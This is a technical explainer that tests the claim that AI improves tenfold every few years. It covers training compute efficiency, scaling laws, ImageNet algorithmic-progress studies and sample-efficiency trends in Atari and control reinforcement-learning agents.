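# Does AI improve tenfold every few years? The evidence on training efficiency, sample efficiency and generalisation

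## What the claim says and how training efficiency is measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program gets better at a task by working through examples rather than by following rules that a programmer wrote. Over the past fifteen years, researchers have kept finding more efficient ways to do this, and people often summarise the trend by saying that AI improves tenfold every few years. They use the phrase for several different quantities, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

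Almost all current AI systems are neural networks, which do large amounts of simple arithmetic to produce an output that depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program sets the parameters by running the network on many examples. For each example, it compares the output with the right answer and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations).

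A language model trains on text cut into tokens, pieces somewhat shorter than a word on average. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2 means the correct next token typically got a probability of about 1 in 7. Researchers normally measure loss on text they kept out of training.

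Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, usually the larger stage, the network learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then shapes it for particular tasks, either with chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used. This makes efficiency harder to measure, because most of the public data concern pretraining.

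Generalisation is performance on cases that differ from those seen in training. The difference can be small (new photographs of familiar kinds of object) or large (a kind of problem absent from the training data), and a model that handles small differences well may still fail on large ones.

### Three claims behind one phrase

"Tenfold every few years" can mean that models do harder tasks. Bengio and colleagues, reviewing evidence published before December 2025, cite an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that pace, a tenfold rise takes just under two years. But such growth has many causes, including bigger budgets, more chips and more text, so it doesn't measure how efficient the methods have become.

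The claim can also mean that reaching the same level of performance takes less compute, which is an improvement in compute efficiency. Researchers call the fall in required compute over time algorithmic progress, although many of their estimates also include the effect of better data.

It can also mean that a model needs less data to reach a fixed level of performance, which is called sample efficiency or data efficiency. People usually have this in mind when they say that a child learns a word from a handful of examples.

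Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a prominent version of the compute claim in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected "on average 0.5 OOMs/yr of compute efficiency". An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, and half of one is a factor of about 3.2. The compute needed for a given result would therefore fall roughly threefold each year, tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four. His example of an efficiency gain, which doesn't take the amount of data into account, is an algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the training compute.

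He based the rate on image classifiers from 2012 to 2021, a field where most research was public. He also used a similar but less certain estimate for language models by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. His best guess for the period from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 was a hundredfold improvement, within a range of tenfold to a thousandfold.

Aschenbrenner was fairly careful to keep other trends out of this number, more so than many people who repeat it. He counted the growth of physical computing power separately, at half an order of magnitude a year. He also kept separate the gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason step by step or use tools. He reported that the cost of *running* a model that scores about 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell nearly a thousandfold in under two years, but warned that this may or may not match the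 savings in training. He discussed sample efficiency only in connection with the "data wall", the prospect of developers running out of text. He wrote that a language model in effect skims a maths textbook, while a student stops, thinks and tries the exercises, so there ought to be ways to extract more from the same pages. He thought it reasonable to guess that the laboratories would find them, but attached no measured rate to this forecast.

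*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes a newer, broader version of the claim, estimating that "effective compute" grows tenfold each year. It multiplies three annual factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which it rounds down to 10. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for slightly less than half of that growth. Hardware and spending account for the rest, so quoting the tenfold figure as a measure of better methods overstates their annual improvement by more than a factor of three.

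### Holding performance fixed

Researchers test the compute claim and the data claim in the same way. They pick a level of performance, such as a certain accuracy on a set of test images or a certain loss on a body of text, and find how much compute (or how many examples) each method, old and new, needs to reach it. They then plot those amounts against the dates of the methods and fit an exponential curve, which falls by the same proportion each year.

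Suppose a method from January 2018 needs 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach the chosen level and a method from January 2020 needs 1 × 10²⁰. The requirement has fallen by a factor of eight, which is three halvings in 24 months, so the halving time is eight months.

Data points from real models are few and scattered, which makes it hard to separate differences between companies from change over time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, gives an extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 reached similar performance with around a fifth of the training compute. The two companies had different methods at the same time, so the gap doesn't measure a month of progress. Treating it as a monthly rate would imply an implausible efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

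The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at different levels of performance, and estimate how much of the improvement is associated with scale and how much with the date. This uses far more of the data, but it requires an assumption about how compute, performance and time are related, and a wrong assumption gives a wrong rate. The usual assumption is that a better method divides the compute requirement by the same factor at every level of performance. If a new method cuts compute by a factor of three in small training runs and thirty in large ones, it has no single efficiency gain, and the measured gain depends on which performance level the researcher chose.

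Measured efficiency also depends on which compute is counted and which test is used. The compute figure normally covers only the training of the model in question. When developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, which makes the small one look more efficient. The performance figure covers only what the test measures. If developers tune a model to a popular benchmark, the saving measured on that benchmark will exceed the saving on the work people want done.

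### From a halving time to a tenfold gain

Some studies report a halving time and others a yearly factor. If the requirement halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it has fallen by a factor of 2^(t/h). Setting that factor to ten gives

time for a tenfold gain = log₂(10) × halving time ≈ 3.32 × halving time.

For a gain of *g* times per year, the tenfold time in years is 1/log₁₀(g).

| Measured rate | Time for a tenfold gain | Total gain over ten years |
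|---|---|---|
| Halving every 8 months | 2.2 years | about 33,000× |
| Halving every 16 months | 4.4 years | about 180× |
| 3× per year | 2.1 years | about 59,000× |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a halving time of eight months for pretraining. All three rates in the table fit the phrase "tenfold every few years", but over a decade the fastest implies a gain more than three hundred times larger than the slowest.

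Published rates for language models vary even more. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60× per year, or a tenfold gain in anywhere from 2.1 years to under seven months. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of around 10× per year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and Ho adds that his answer might change from one day to the next. If that guess is right, Aschenbrenner's figure was too low and "every few years" is too slow, but the interval is too wide to rule his figure out.

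### Trading model size against data

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models at DeepMind, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens:

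L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text, and shrinks as the amount of text grows. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the training runs. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND.

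The published constants were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. It found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had added further error. The refitted values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

With these one can work out what a larger model does to the need for data. A model with 4 billion parameters and 80 billion tokens of training text has a predicted loss of 2.25. A bigger model has a smaller A/N^α, which leaves room for a bigger B/D^β at the same total, so less text will do:

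| Parameters | Tokens needed for a loss of 2.25 | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 8 billion | 46 billion | 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 16 billion | 32 billion | 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |

Making the model four times larger cuts the text needed by 60% and raises the compute by about 60%. But even with infinitely many parameters, the formula requires about 12 billion tokens to reach this loss. The method is the same in every row, and the developer has only spent more. A falling need for data is therefore weak evidence of better methods unless the comparison also controls for model size.

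The formula is less reliable beyond the range of the training runs used to fit it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that match the runs at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, these alternative fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. The ambiguity should matter much less within the range of the original runs, which covers the table above, because every candidate fit has to pass close to the same data points.

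### Why a compute saving need not save data

Training compute is the product of the operations per example, the number of different examples and the number of passes over them. A new method can reduce any one of these without changing the others.

Suppose an image classifier needs one million labelled photographs, seen once each, and training takes 2 billion operations per photograph, or 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in total. A redesigned network reaches the same accuracy with 1 billion operations per photograph but still needs a million photographs. Compute efficiency has doubled and sample efficiency hasn't changed. Further redesigns could cut the operations per photograph to a tenth of the original, which would satisfy the compute claim but wouldn't help a hospital that has only two thousand scans of a rare disease.

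A method can also use less data but more compute. If it needs only 500,000 photographs but processes each one eight times, at 1 billion operations per pass, it halves the data but uses 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, double the original compute.

A well-known gain in language modelling used more data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their training runs that developers were making models too large and training them on too little text. They spent the same compute as Gopher on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. Ho and colleagues calculate that shifting compute from parameters to data in this way cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. With the corrected constants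 and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, matching Gopher's predicted loss would take about 46 billion parameters and 920 billion tokens, which is half of Gopher's compute and three times its text.

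## Image classification: the compute needed to match a fixed accuracy

Image classification has a long public record for this kind of measurement. ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million hand-labelled photographs, and from 2010 an annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. Every entrant trained on the same photographs and was scored on the same held-out test. The usual score was top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the right category isn't among the model's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest. The accuracy of the 2012 winner, a neural network called AlexNet, became the target for the first efficiency study.

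### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared AlexNet with more than a dozen later networks, mostly by training public versions of them. Their target was the 79.1% top-5 accuracy that their own AlexNet reached, somewhat below the 83.0% in the original AlexNet paper. They calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the number of epochs (passes through the training photographs) it needed to reach the target by the number of photographs and the operations per photograph.

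AlexNet took 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per photograph. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion. Both trained on the same 1.28 million photographs, so the saving is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39), or about 44. The networks that held the record along the way got there by different routes:

| Record holder | Fewer epochs | Fewer operations per photograph | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
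| AlexNet (2012) | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 (2017) | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet did more arithmetic per image than AlexNet but needed far fewer passes through the training data to reach the target accuracy. The trend follows only the network that needed the least compute among those available at each date, so it leaves out many others. VGG-11, for example, needed nearly 40% more compute than AlexNet to reach the target, although it ended up more accurate.

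The compute needed fell 44-fold over seven years, which Hernandez and Brown estimate as a halving every 16 months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about 53 months, or 4.4 years. They compare the 44-fold fall with the original form of Moore's law, which would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

Hernandez and Brown credit several design changes for the fall in compute. Sparser networks leave out many of the connections between units. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers passing between layers to keep them in a steady range, and residual connections carry a layer's input forward alongside its output. Choosing a suitable size also helped. Shrinking ResNet-50, a large network from 2015, cut the compute needed to train it to AlexNet's level by a factor of 2.1. Hernandez and Brown didn't test each change separately, so this list is more informed opinion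 than measurement.

The 44-fold figure depends on some arbitrary details. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold and the halving time about 18 months. The figure also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the parameters. Under the standard settings, it falls tenfold after 30 epochs, and many networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown instead lowered it gradually for every network except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold while barely changing the final accuracy.

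EfficientNet's compute figure covers only the final training run, not the automated search that helped produce the design. Excluding EfficientNet makes little difference to the rate, because ShuffleNet v2 had already reached a 25-fold reduction in 2018. The rate was also similar for a harder target. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match ResNet-50's accuracy (92.9% top-5) had fallen tenfold by 2019, halving every 17 months.

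"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" argues that 44-fold understates the progress of the period. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had managed, so a measurement that starts with AlexNet leaves out that large advance. The methods of 2011 might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match it, but this was too expensive to test. This is a fair objection to using 44-fold as a measure of all progress in vision, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that, once a system has reached a given accuracy, later systems can match it with less compute.

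*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) provides a partial check by comparing accuracy at a fixed number of operations per photograph. AlexNet got 56.5% of photographs right with its first guess. EfficientNet-B1 got 79.1% with about the same number of operations per photograph and no extra training data. The comparison leaves out the number of epochs, so it can't confirm the 16-month figure, but it does show that more compute wasn't the only reason vision improved.

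### One formula for a hundred classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to published results. They extended an existing dataset of 124 vision models tested on ImageNet, taking at most three from any paper. Where they could, they worked out each model's training compute from its architecture and the number of epochs and training images. Otherwise they estimated it from the hardware and the training time.

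Their measure of performance is top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs a model gets right with its first guess. Apart from a noise term, the model is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(compute)

D = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × log(training images)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so accuracy can't exceed either of the two factors. More compute raises the first factor and more images raise the second. The two year terms stand for better methods. If α_year is positive, a later network matches an earlier one that had more compute, and if β_year is positive, it matches an earlier one that had more images.

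The ratio of α_year to α_compute gives the annual growth in effective compute, which is the compute that would have been needed to reach the same accuracy with 2012 methods. Refitting the model to resampled versions of the dataset gave an average doubling time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. Each doubling of effective compute halves the compute required, so a tenfold reduction takes about two and a half years on the central estimate, and from about one to seven years across the interval. The central rate is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, slightly below the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner used.

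Erdil and Besiroglu also wanted to know how much of the improvement between two particular models came from better methods and how much from more compute or more images. The difficulty is that the answer depends on which factor one changes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four combinations reach these accuracies:

| | Small compute budget | Large compute budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60% | 64% |
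| New method | 70% | 78% |

The total gain is 18 points. If the method changes first, it accounts for 10 points and compute for 8. If compute changes first, it accounts for only 4 points and the method for 14, because the new method makes better use of large amounts of compute. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders, which gives 12 points for the method and 6 for compute. With images as a third factor, there are six orders to average.

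AlexNet and ResNet-50 were trained on the same number of images, so the improvement between them came only from methods and compute. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 65% of it to better methods and 35% to compute. For the later improvement from ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e, they attribute 30% to methods, 42% to compute and 28% to extra images. In their summary of the work, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), they put the overall split at roughly 45% compute, 45% methods and 10% data. Any error in the formula would affect these shares, because they used it to predict the mixed cases, such as an old method on a modern budget, instead of training those models.

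### Savings in compute and savings in data

Better methods mainly saved compute, which is the finding that matters most for the tenfold claim. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that these methods multiplied effective compute by about 2.7 each year and the effective number of training images by about 1.5 (logarithmic rates of 101% and 38%). When Shapley values are used to divide up the gain in accuracy, compute-saving improvements explain between four and eleven times as much of it as data-saving ones do.

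The formula can separate savings in compute from savings in images only when it is fitted to the whole sample. If two networks used the same compute and the same images, and the later one is more accurate, that pair alone can't show which kind of saving the later network's designers made. Across the whole sample, the fitted α_year is higher if later networks outperform earlier ones mostly where compute was the tighter limit, and β_year is higher if they do so mostly where images were.

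This works only if the sample contains enough networks of both sorts, which is a weakness here. All the networks trained on the standard ImageNet set used the same number of images, so they give no information about the effect of a larger or smaller set. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they can't estimate the data terms precisely from their dataset. To stop the fit from producing unrealistic values, they added priors, which are starting assumptions that pull the coefficients towards zero. Priors like these affect the estimates most where there is least evidence.

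The 95% interval runs from 25% to 215% a year for compute and from −47% to 134% for data, so the two overlap a great deal. The central estimate for data implies a tenfold saving in about six years, but the interval allows for one in under two years and also for no saving at all. There is good evidence that methods saved compute, but the evidence that they saved much less data than compute is only suggestive, and it falls far short of showing that they saved no data.

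The contest results are a reason to be cautious about this finding. The winning error rate fell from 16.4% to 2.25% while the training photographs stayed the same, so the later systems got more out of them. But the most accurate networks also used far more compute over time, and according to the fit, most of the improvement came from the extra compute and better use of it.

The two studies also use "data" differently, which can mislead readers who compare them. Hernandez and Brown describe the fall in epochs, or passes through the training set, as "data efficiency", which would make most of their 44-fold gain a saving in data. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but it still trained on all 1.28 million photographs. Erdil and Besiroglu use "data" to mean the number of different images, so they count fewer passes as a saving in compute. OpenAI's announcement of Hernandez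 and Brown's results lists sample efficiency as a separate measure that matters when data are scarce. Neither study tested sample efficiency directly, which would mean training old and new networks on smaller and smaller sets of photographs to see when each falls below the target accuracy.

### Why the halving times differ

The sixteen-month estimate falls well within the interval around the nine-month estimate, so the two are statistically compatible. But the first is nearly twice as long, and several things could explain the difference.

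Erdil and Besiroglu attribute this partly to the target accuracy. AlexNet's accuracy is low by later standards, and they argue that a low target makes better methods look less important because early networks could have reached it by using more compute. By their formula, the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60%, every 6.7 months for 80% and in under one month for 88%. The last figure is so short because the formula limits the accuracy a method can reach with a given number of images. With 2012 methods and AlexNet's number of images, the fitted limit is about 86%, and the compute needed grows without bound as the target approaches it.

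But the accuracy target can't explain most of the gap. At 60% top-1 accuracy, which is close to AlexNet's own level, the formula still gives a halving time of 7.7 months, about half of what Hernandez and Brown measured. When they raised their target to ResNet-50's accuracy, the halving time rose slightly.

The samples also differ. Hernandez and Brown ran modern re-implementations, which can give an old network the benefit of later improvements. They note that their AlexNet probably started from better initial parameters than the original. This makes the old network appear to need less compute, so progress looks slower. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded re-implementations for this reason. They also excluded networks designed by automated search, the sort of model that set the 44-fold record. They suggest that their figure also includes gains from faster software libraries. This seems less convincing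 where they counted operations directly, because a faster library shortens training without reducing the number of operations.

Finally, the two studies differ in what compute they count and how they fit a trend. Hernandez and Brown counted compute only until a network reached the target accuracy, and fitted their trend to the record holders. Erdil and Besiroglu counted whole training runs and fitted a single constant rate to networks of very different accuracy, so their result depends on their formula being right. They chose a constant rate because the dataset was too small to support anything more detailed, and they warn against concluding that progress was steady. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month figure is therefore a more direct but narrower measurement than the nine-month figure, which relies on stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues later built on Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical approach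 to study language models.

No later study appears to have replaced either figure, so the rates quoted for image classifiers today describe roughly the decade after AlexNet. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) relied on the 44-fold result when it put the gain in training efficiency at tenfold every two to five years in fields such as image classification. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses their nine-month doubling time for vision.

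## Game-playing and control agents: the experience needed to reach a fixed score

Research on reinforcement learning measures sample efficiency directly, unlike the image-classification studies. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error in an environment such as a video game. At each step it receives an observation (usually the current screen), picks an action and gets a reward, such as the points it has just scored. Training adjusts the agent so that its actions bring in more reward over time.

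An agent produces its own training data by playing, so researchers can count how many steps of play, or samples, it needed to reach a given score. Samples are very easy to collect in a fast simulator, but a robot has to collect each one in real time and can damage itself or its surroundings.

### Counting samples instead of operations

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defined sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. Dorner read S off published training curves, which plot an agent's score against its experience, and didn't rerun any algorithms. For the date of each paper, Dorner recorded the smallest S achieved by then, and fitted an exponential curve to these values. Long periods without a new record therefore lower the estimated rate of improvement.

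The main test was a set of 57 Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s, in which the agent sees only the screen. To make the games comparable, researchers normalise each score:

normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

The human figure is a professional games tester's average score after about two hours of practice, so a score of 1 matches the tester. Dorner took the median over the 57 games. The first target was the median score of DQN, the DeepMind agent that set the standard for these games in 2015. The number of frames needed to match it halved about every 11 months. The number needed to match C51, a stronger agent from 2017, halved every 18 months.

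Dorner also looked at control tasks, in which an agent moves a simulated body, such as a two-legged "cheetah" that has to run. The agent receives the simulator's exact state, including positions and speeds, in one group of tasks and works from images in the other.

| Tasks | Doubling time of sample efficiency | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 10 to 18 months | 2.8 to 5.0 years |
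| Control from simulator states | 5 to 24 months | 1.4 to 6.6 years |
| Control from images | 4 to 9 months | 1.1 to 2.5 years |

These rates are in the same range as those for compute in image classification, but they measure data, so they give some support to "tenfold every few years" as a claim about sample efficiency too. The image-based control figures are the least reliable, because that set of tasks dates only from 2018. The doubling time also depends heavily on the target score. For a simulated one-legged hopper, it was 24 months at a score of 1,000 and 8 months at 3,000.

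### What else changed while efficiency rose

Agents came to use far more experience over the same period. DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, and by 2020 the largest project used 90 billion, 450 times as many. At the games' normal speed of 60 frames a second, that is an increase from 39 days of continuous play to over 47 years. Simulators and parallel computing made this practical. DeepMind's MuZero processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours in 2019, while DQN took nine and a half days to process its 200 million.

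Dorner therefore compared the best median score at 200 million frames with the best score at any number of frames. The first doubled about every 23 months and the second about every 12. Dorner interprets this as roughly half of the progress coming from more samples and the other half from a mixture of better algorithms and more compute. Both trends rest on few data points, so the even split is only approximate. Even so, record scores alone would have given a misleading picture of how efficiently agents were learning.

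Progress was also uneven. The frontier hardly moved in 2016, and C51 was only slightly more efficient than an agent published over 18 months earlier. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up the easy improvements by 2015 and needed a new idea. In 2017, C51 and related agents provided one by predicting the whole range of possible future rewards instead of just the average. In Dorner's data, the last sample-efficiency record on the 57 games dates from 2018.

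With so few records, the fitted rate can depend heavily on the fitting method. The record for matching C51's score changed only once in three years. Dorner's main method gives a doubling time of 18 months for that target. Fitting only the dates when the record improved gives 1.2 months, and fitting the record continuously up to August 2020 gives 43 months. The estimates for DQN's score vary much less, from 8 to 12 months.

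Some apparent advances came from retuning an old method. Rainbow, from 2017, combined several improvements to DQN. In 2019 and 2020, two groups changed its settings to make more training updates per frame of play, which raised its sample efficiency at low amounts of data more than tenfold. One of the retuned versions used 32 times as much compute per sample. The 57-game doubling times exclude these results, but they show how much sample efficiency researchers had forgone when samples were easy to generate and they judged methods by final scores. If researchers focused more on sample efficiency in later papers, part of the measured trend reflects that change in priorities.

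Dorner warns against extrapolating the trends. If the rate of improvement on one image-based walking task continued, an agent would learn the task from a single sample within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible. All the measurements also come from simulators. Benchmarks for physical robots existed, but too few researchers had reported results on them for Dorner to estimate a trend.

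### Learning Atari in two hours

Dorner's data end in 2020. By then, researchers interested in sample efficiency were turning to Atari 100k, a test from 2019. It uses 26 of the Atari games and allows an agent 100,000 actions in each. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes, of play per game, about as long as the human tester had to practise. Dorner compared how much experience agents needed to reach a fixed score. Atari 100k instead compares scores after a fixed amount of experience, so a rising score shows that agents are learning more from the same data but doesn't give a doubling time.

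*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human tester on this test in both mean and median score. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an improved successor that also handles control tasks. The table shows figures from these two papers for several agents, and from *DyMoDreamer* (2025) for a more recent one. Some of the agents learn a model of the game and use it to simulate play, which the next part explains.

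| Agent | Simulates play? | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | Yes | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| SPR (2020) | No | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Yes | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Yes | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| BBF (2023) | No | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Yes | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | Yes | 1.57 | 0.71 |

EfficientZero V2 was still the record holder in mid-2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025).

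The means are so high because of a few games. Breakout and Demon Attack alone contribute about two-fifths of EfficientZero V2's total. The agent beats the human tester in 15 of the 26 games, but in the detective game Private Eye it gets about a thousandth of the tester's normalised score, and in Freeway it scores zero. The only reward in Freeway comes from getting a chicken all the way across a busy road, which random play almost never achieves, so the agent has nothing to learn from. DyMoDreamer dealt with this by making its agent's choices much less random in that one game.

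The human tester is also a modest standard. Dorner notes that the median human world record is 44 times the tester's normalised score. The tester had more experience than the two hours of practice, since people bring a lifetime of knowledge to a new game and do much worse when experimenters remove the visual cues they rely on.

On the same 26 games, DQN had a mean score of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 after 200 million frames. EfficientZero did about as well with 500 times less data. That amounts to sample efficiency doubling roughly every nine months between February 2015 and November 2021, or growing tenfold every two and a half years, which is close to Dorner's estimate for DQN's score on all 57 games. The true saving may be smaller, because DQN may have reached a similar score before the end of its 200 million frames.

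*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) compared how much experience agents needed to reach a human-level score, using the average of the middle half of all runs. Its agent, BBF, needed a fifth as much as its direct predecessor and at most a sixteenth as much as older agents, including DQN.

Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, object that such a small budget encourages researchers to concentrate on games that are easy to explore. They chose a much harder target, beating the human tester in all 57 games. DeepMind's Agent57 first did this in 2020, using 78 billion frames. Their own agent, MEME, used 390 million, a 200-fold reduction in about two and a half years.

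That would be a doubling every four months, much faster than Dorner's rates for Atari. But the slowest game determines when an agent has beaten all 57, so progress on one or two hard games can change the total a lot. Across individual games, the saving ranged from 9-fold to 721-fold, with a median of 35-fold. Agent57's developers had also aimed for generality with little regard for how much data it took, which left a lot of room for savings. Even after the improvement, the agent needed 390 million frames, or 75 days of continuous play, so the two-hour results are a poor guide to how much experience the hardest games require.

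### How simulated play replaces real play

A learned model of an environment is called a world model. It predicts what will happen after each possible action, so the agent can try things out without touching the real game. EfficientZero and its successor work roughly as follows:

1. The agent plays the real game and stores the screens, actions and rewards in a replay buffer, a record of past play.
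2. One network condenses each screen into a list of numbers, called a state. A second takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. This second network is the world model, and training pushes its predicted state towards the one computed from the real next screen.
3. Before each move, the agent searches through possible sequences of actions inside the world model. A policy network suggests promising actions, and a value network estimates how much reward will follow from the last state reached.
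4. Training then shifts the policy network towards the action that the search preferred, and the value network towards a better estimate of future reward.
5. Later, the program returns to positions in the replay buffer and searches them again with the improved networks, which gives it better training targets from the same real experience.

The search scores a sequence of *k* actions by adding up the predicted rewards and the estimated value of the final state:

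r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k v

Here r₀ is the reward predicted for the first action, v is the value network's estimate and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Steps 3 to 5 can use a lot of compute, but only the move the agent finally makes produces new frames from the real game.

This works only if the world model is accurate. MuZero, which EfficientZero builds on, already had a world model and search. Yet its mean score in tests by Ye and colleagues was only 0.56, below that of SPR, which doesn't simulate play. MuZero's world model learned only from rewards, values and chosen actions, which carry little information when the agent has played for just two hours. EfficientZero also compares each predicted state with the real next one, which supplies hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. When Ye and colleagues removed this comparison,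 EfficientZero's mean score fell from 1.94 to 0.88.

EfficientZero makes two further changes to limit errors. First, it predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one, because the exact timing of a reward is hard to predict. In Pong, for example, it's easier to predict that a player who doesn't move will soon lose a point than to predict the exact frame when it will happen. Second, it uses fewer of the recorded rewards from early games in the replay buffer and estimates the rest with a fresh search. A weaker version of the agent played those games, so their rewards are a poor guide to what the current version would achieve. Removing either change lowered the mean score to about 1.5.

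DreamerV3 uses its world model to simulate sequences of 15 steps and develops its behaviour from them, instead of searching before each move. Wang and colleagues suspect that 15 steps is too many, because the model's errors build up. On 20 control tasks with image input, EfficientZero V2 had a mean score 45% higher than DreamerV3's after the same small number of interactions. But on 20 tasks with simulator states as input, another agent, TD-MPC2, did slightly better than EfficientZero V2. Wang and colleagues also found that their agent's lead shrank as all the agents got more data.

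BBF saves a lot of experience without simulating play, mainly by reusing old samples more often. DQN made one training update for every four steps of play, while BBF makes eight updates for every step, or 32 times as many. Networks that train this heavily on a small amount of data tend to overfit to their early experience and then learn poorly from new experience. Schwarzer and colleagues counter this by resetting the network every 40,000 updates. They return the later layers to random values and move the earlier ones halfway towards random values. The agent keeps its replay buffer, so it can learn from the stored experience again.

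BBF's scores on the 26 games are close to DQN's, but it took 100,000 steps of play where DQN took 50 million, a 500-fold reduction. The number of updates fell only 16-fold, from 12.5 million to 800,000, and each of BBF's updates involves a much larger network, so the saving in data is far larger than any saving in compute.

More compute doesn't always improve sample efficiency, though. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined five copies of BBF and averaged their estimates of future reward. The score, again averaged over the middle half of runs, rose from 0.84 to 0.96, using about eight times as much compute. When they instead widened a single network to a similar total size, compute rose 14-fold and the score fell to 0.72, probably because of overfitting. EfficientZero, which uses search, performed similarly to BBF but took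 at least four times as long to run.

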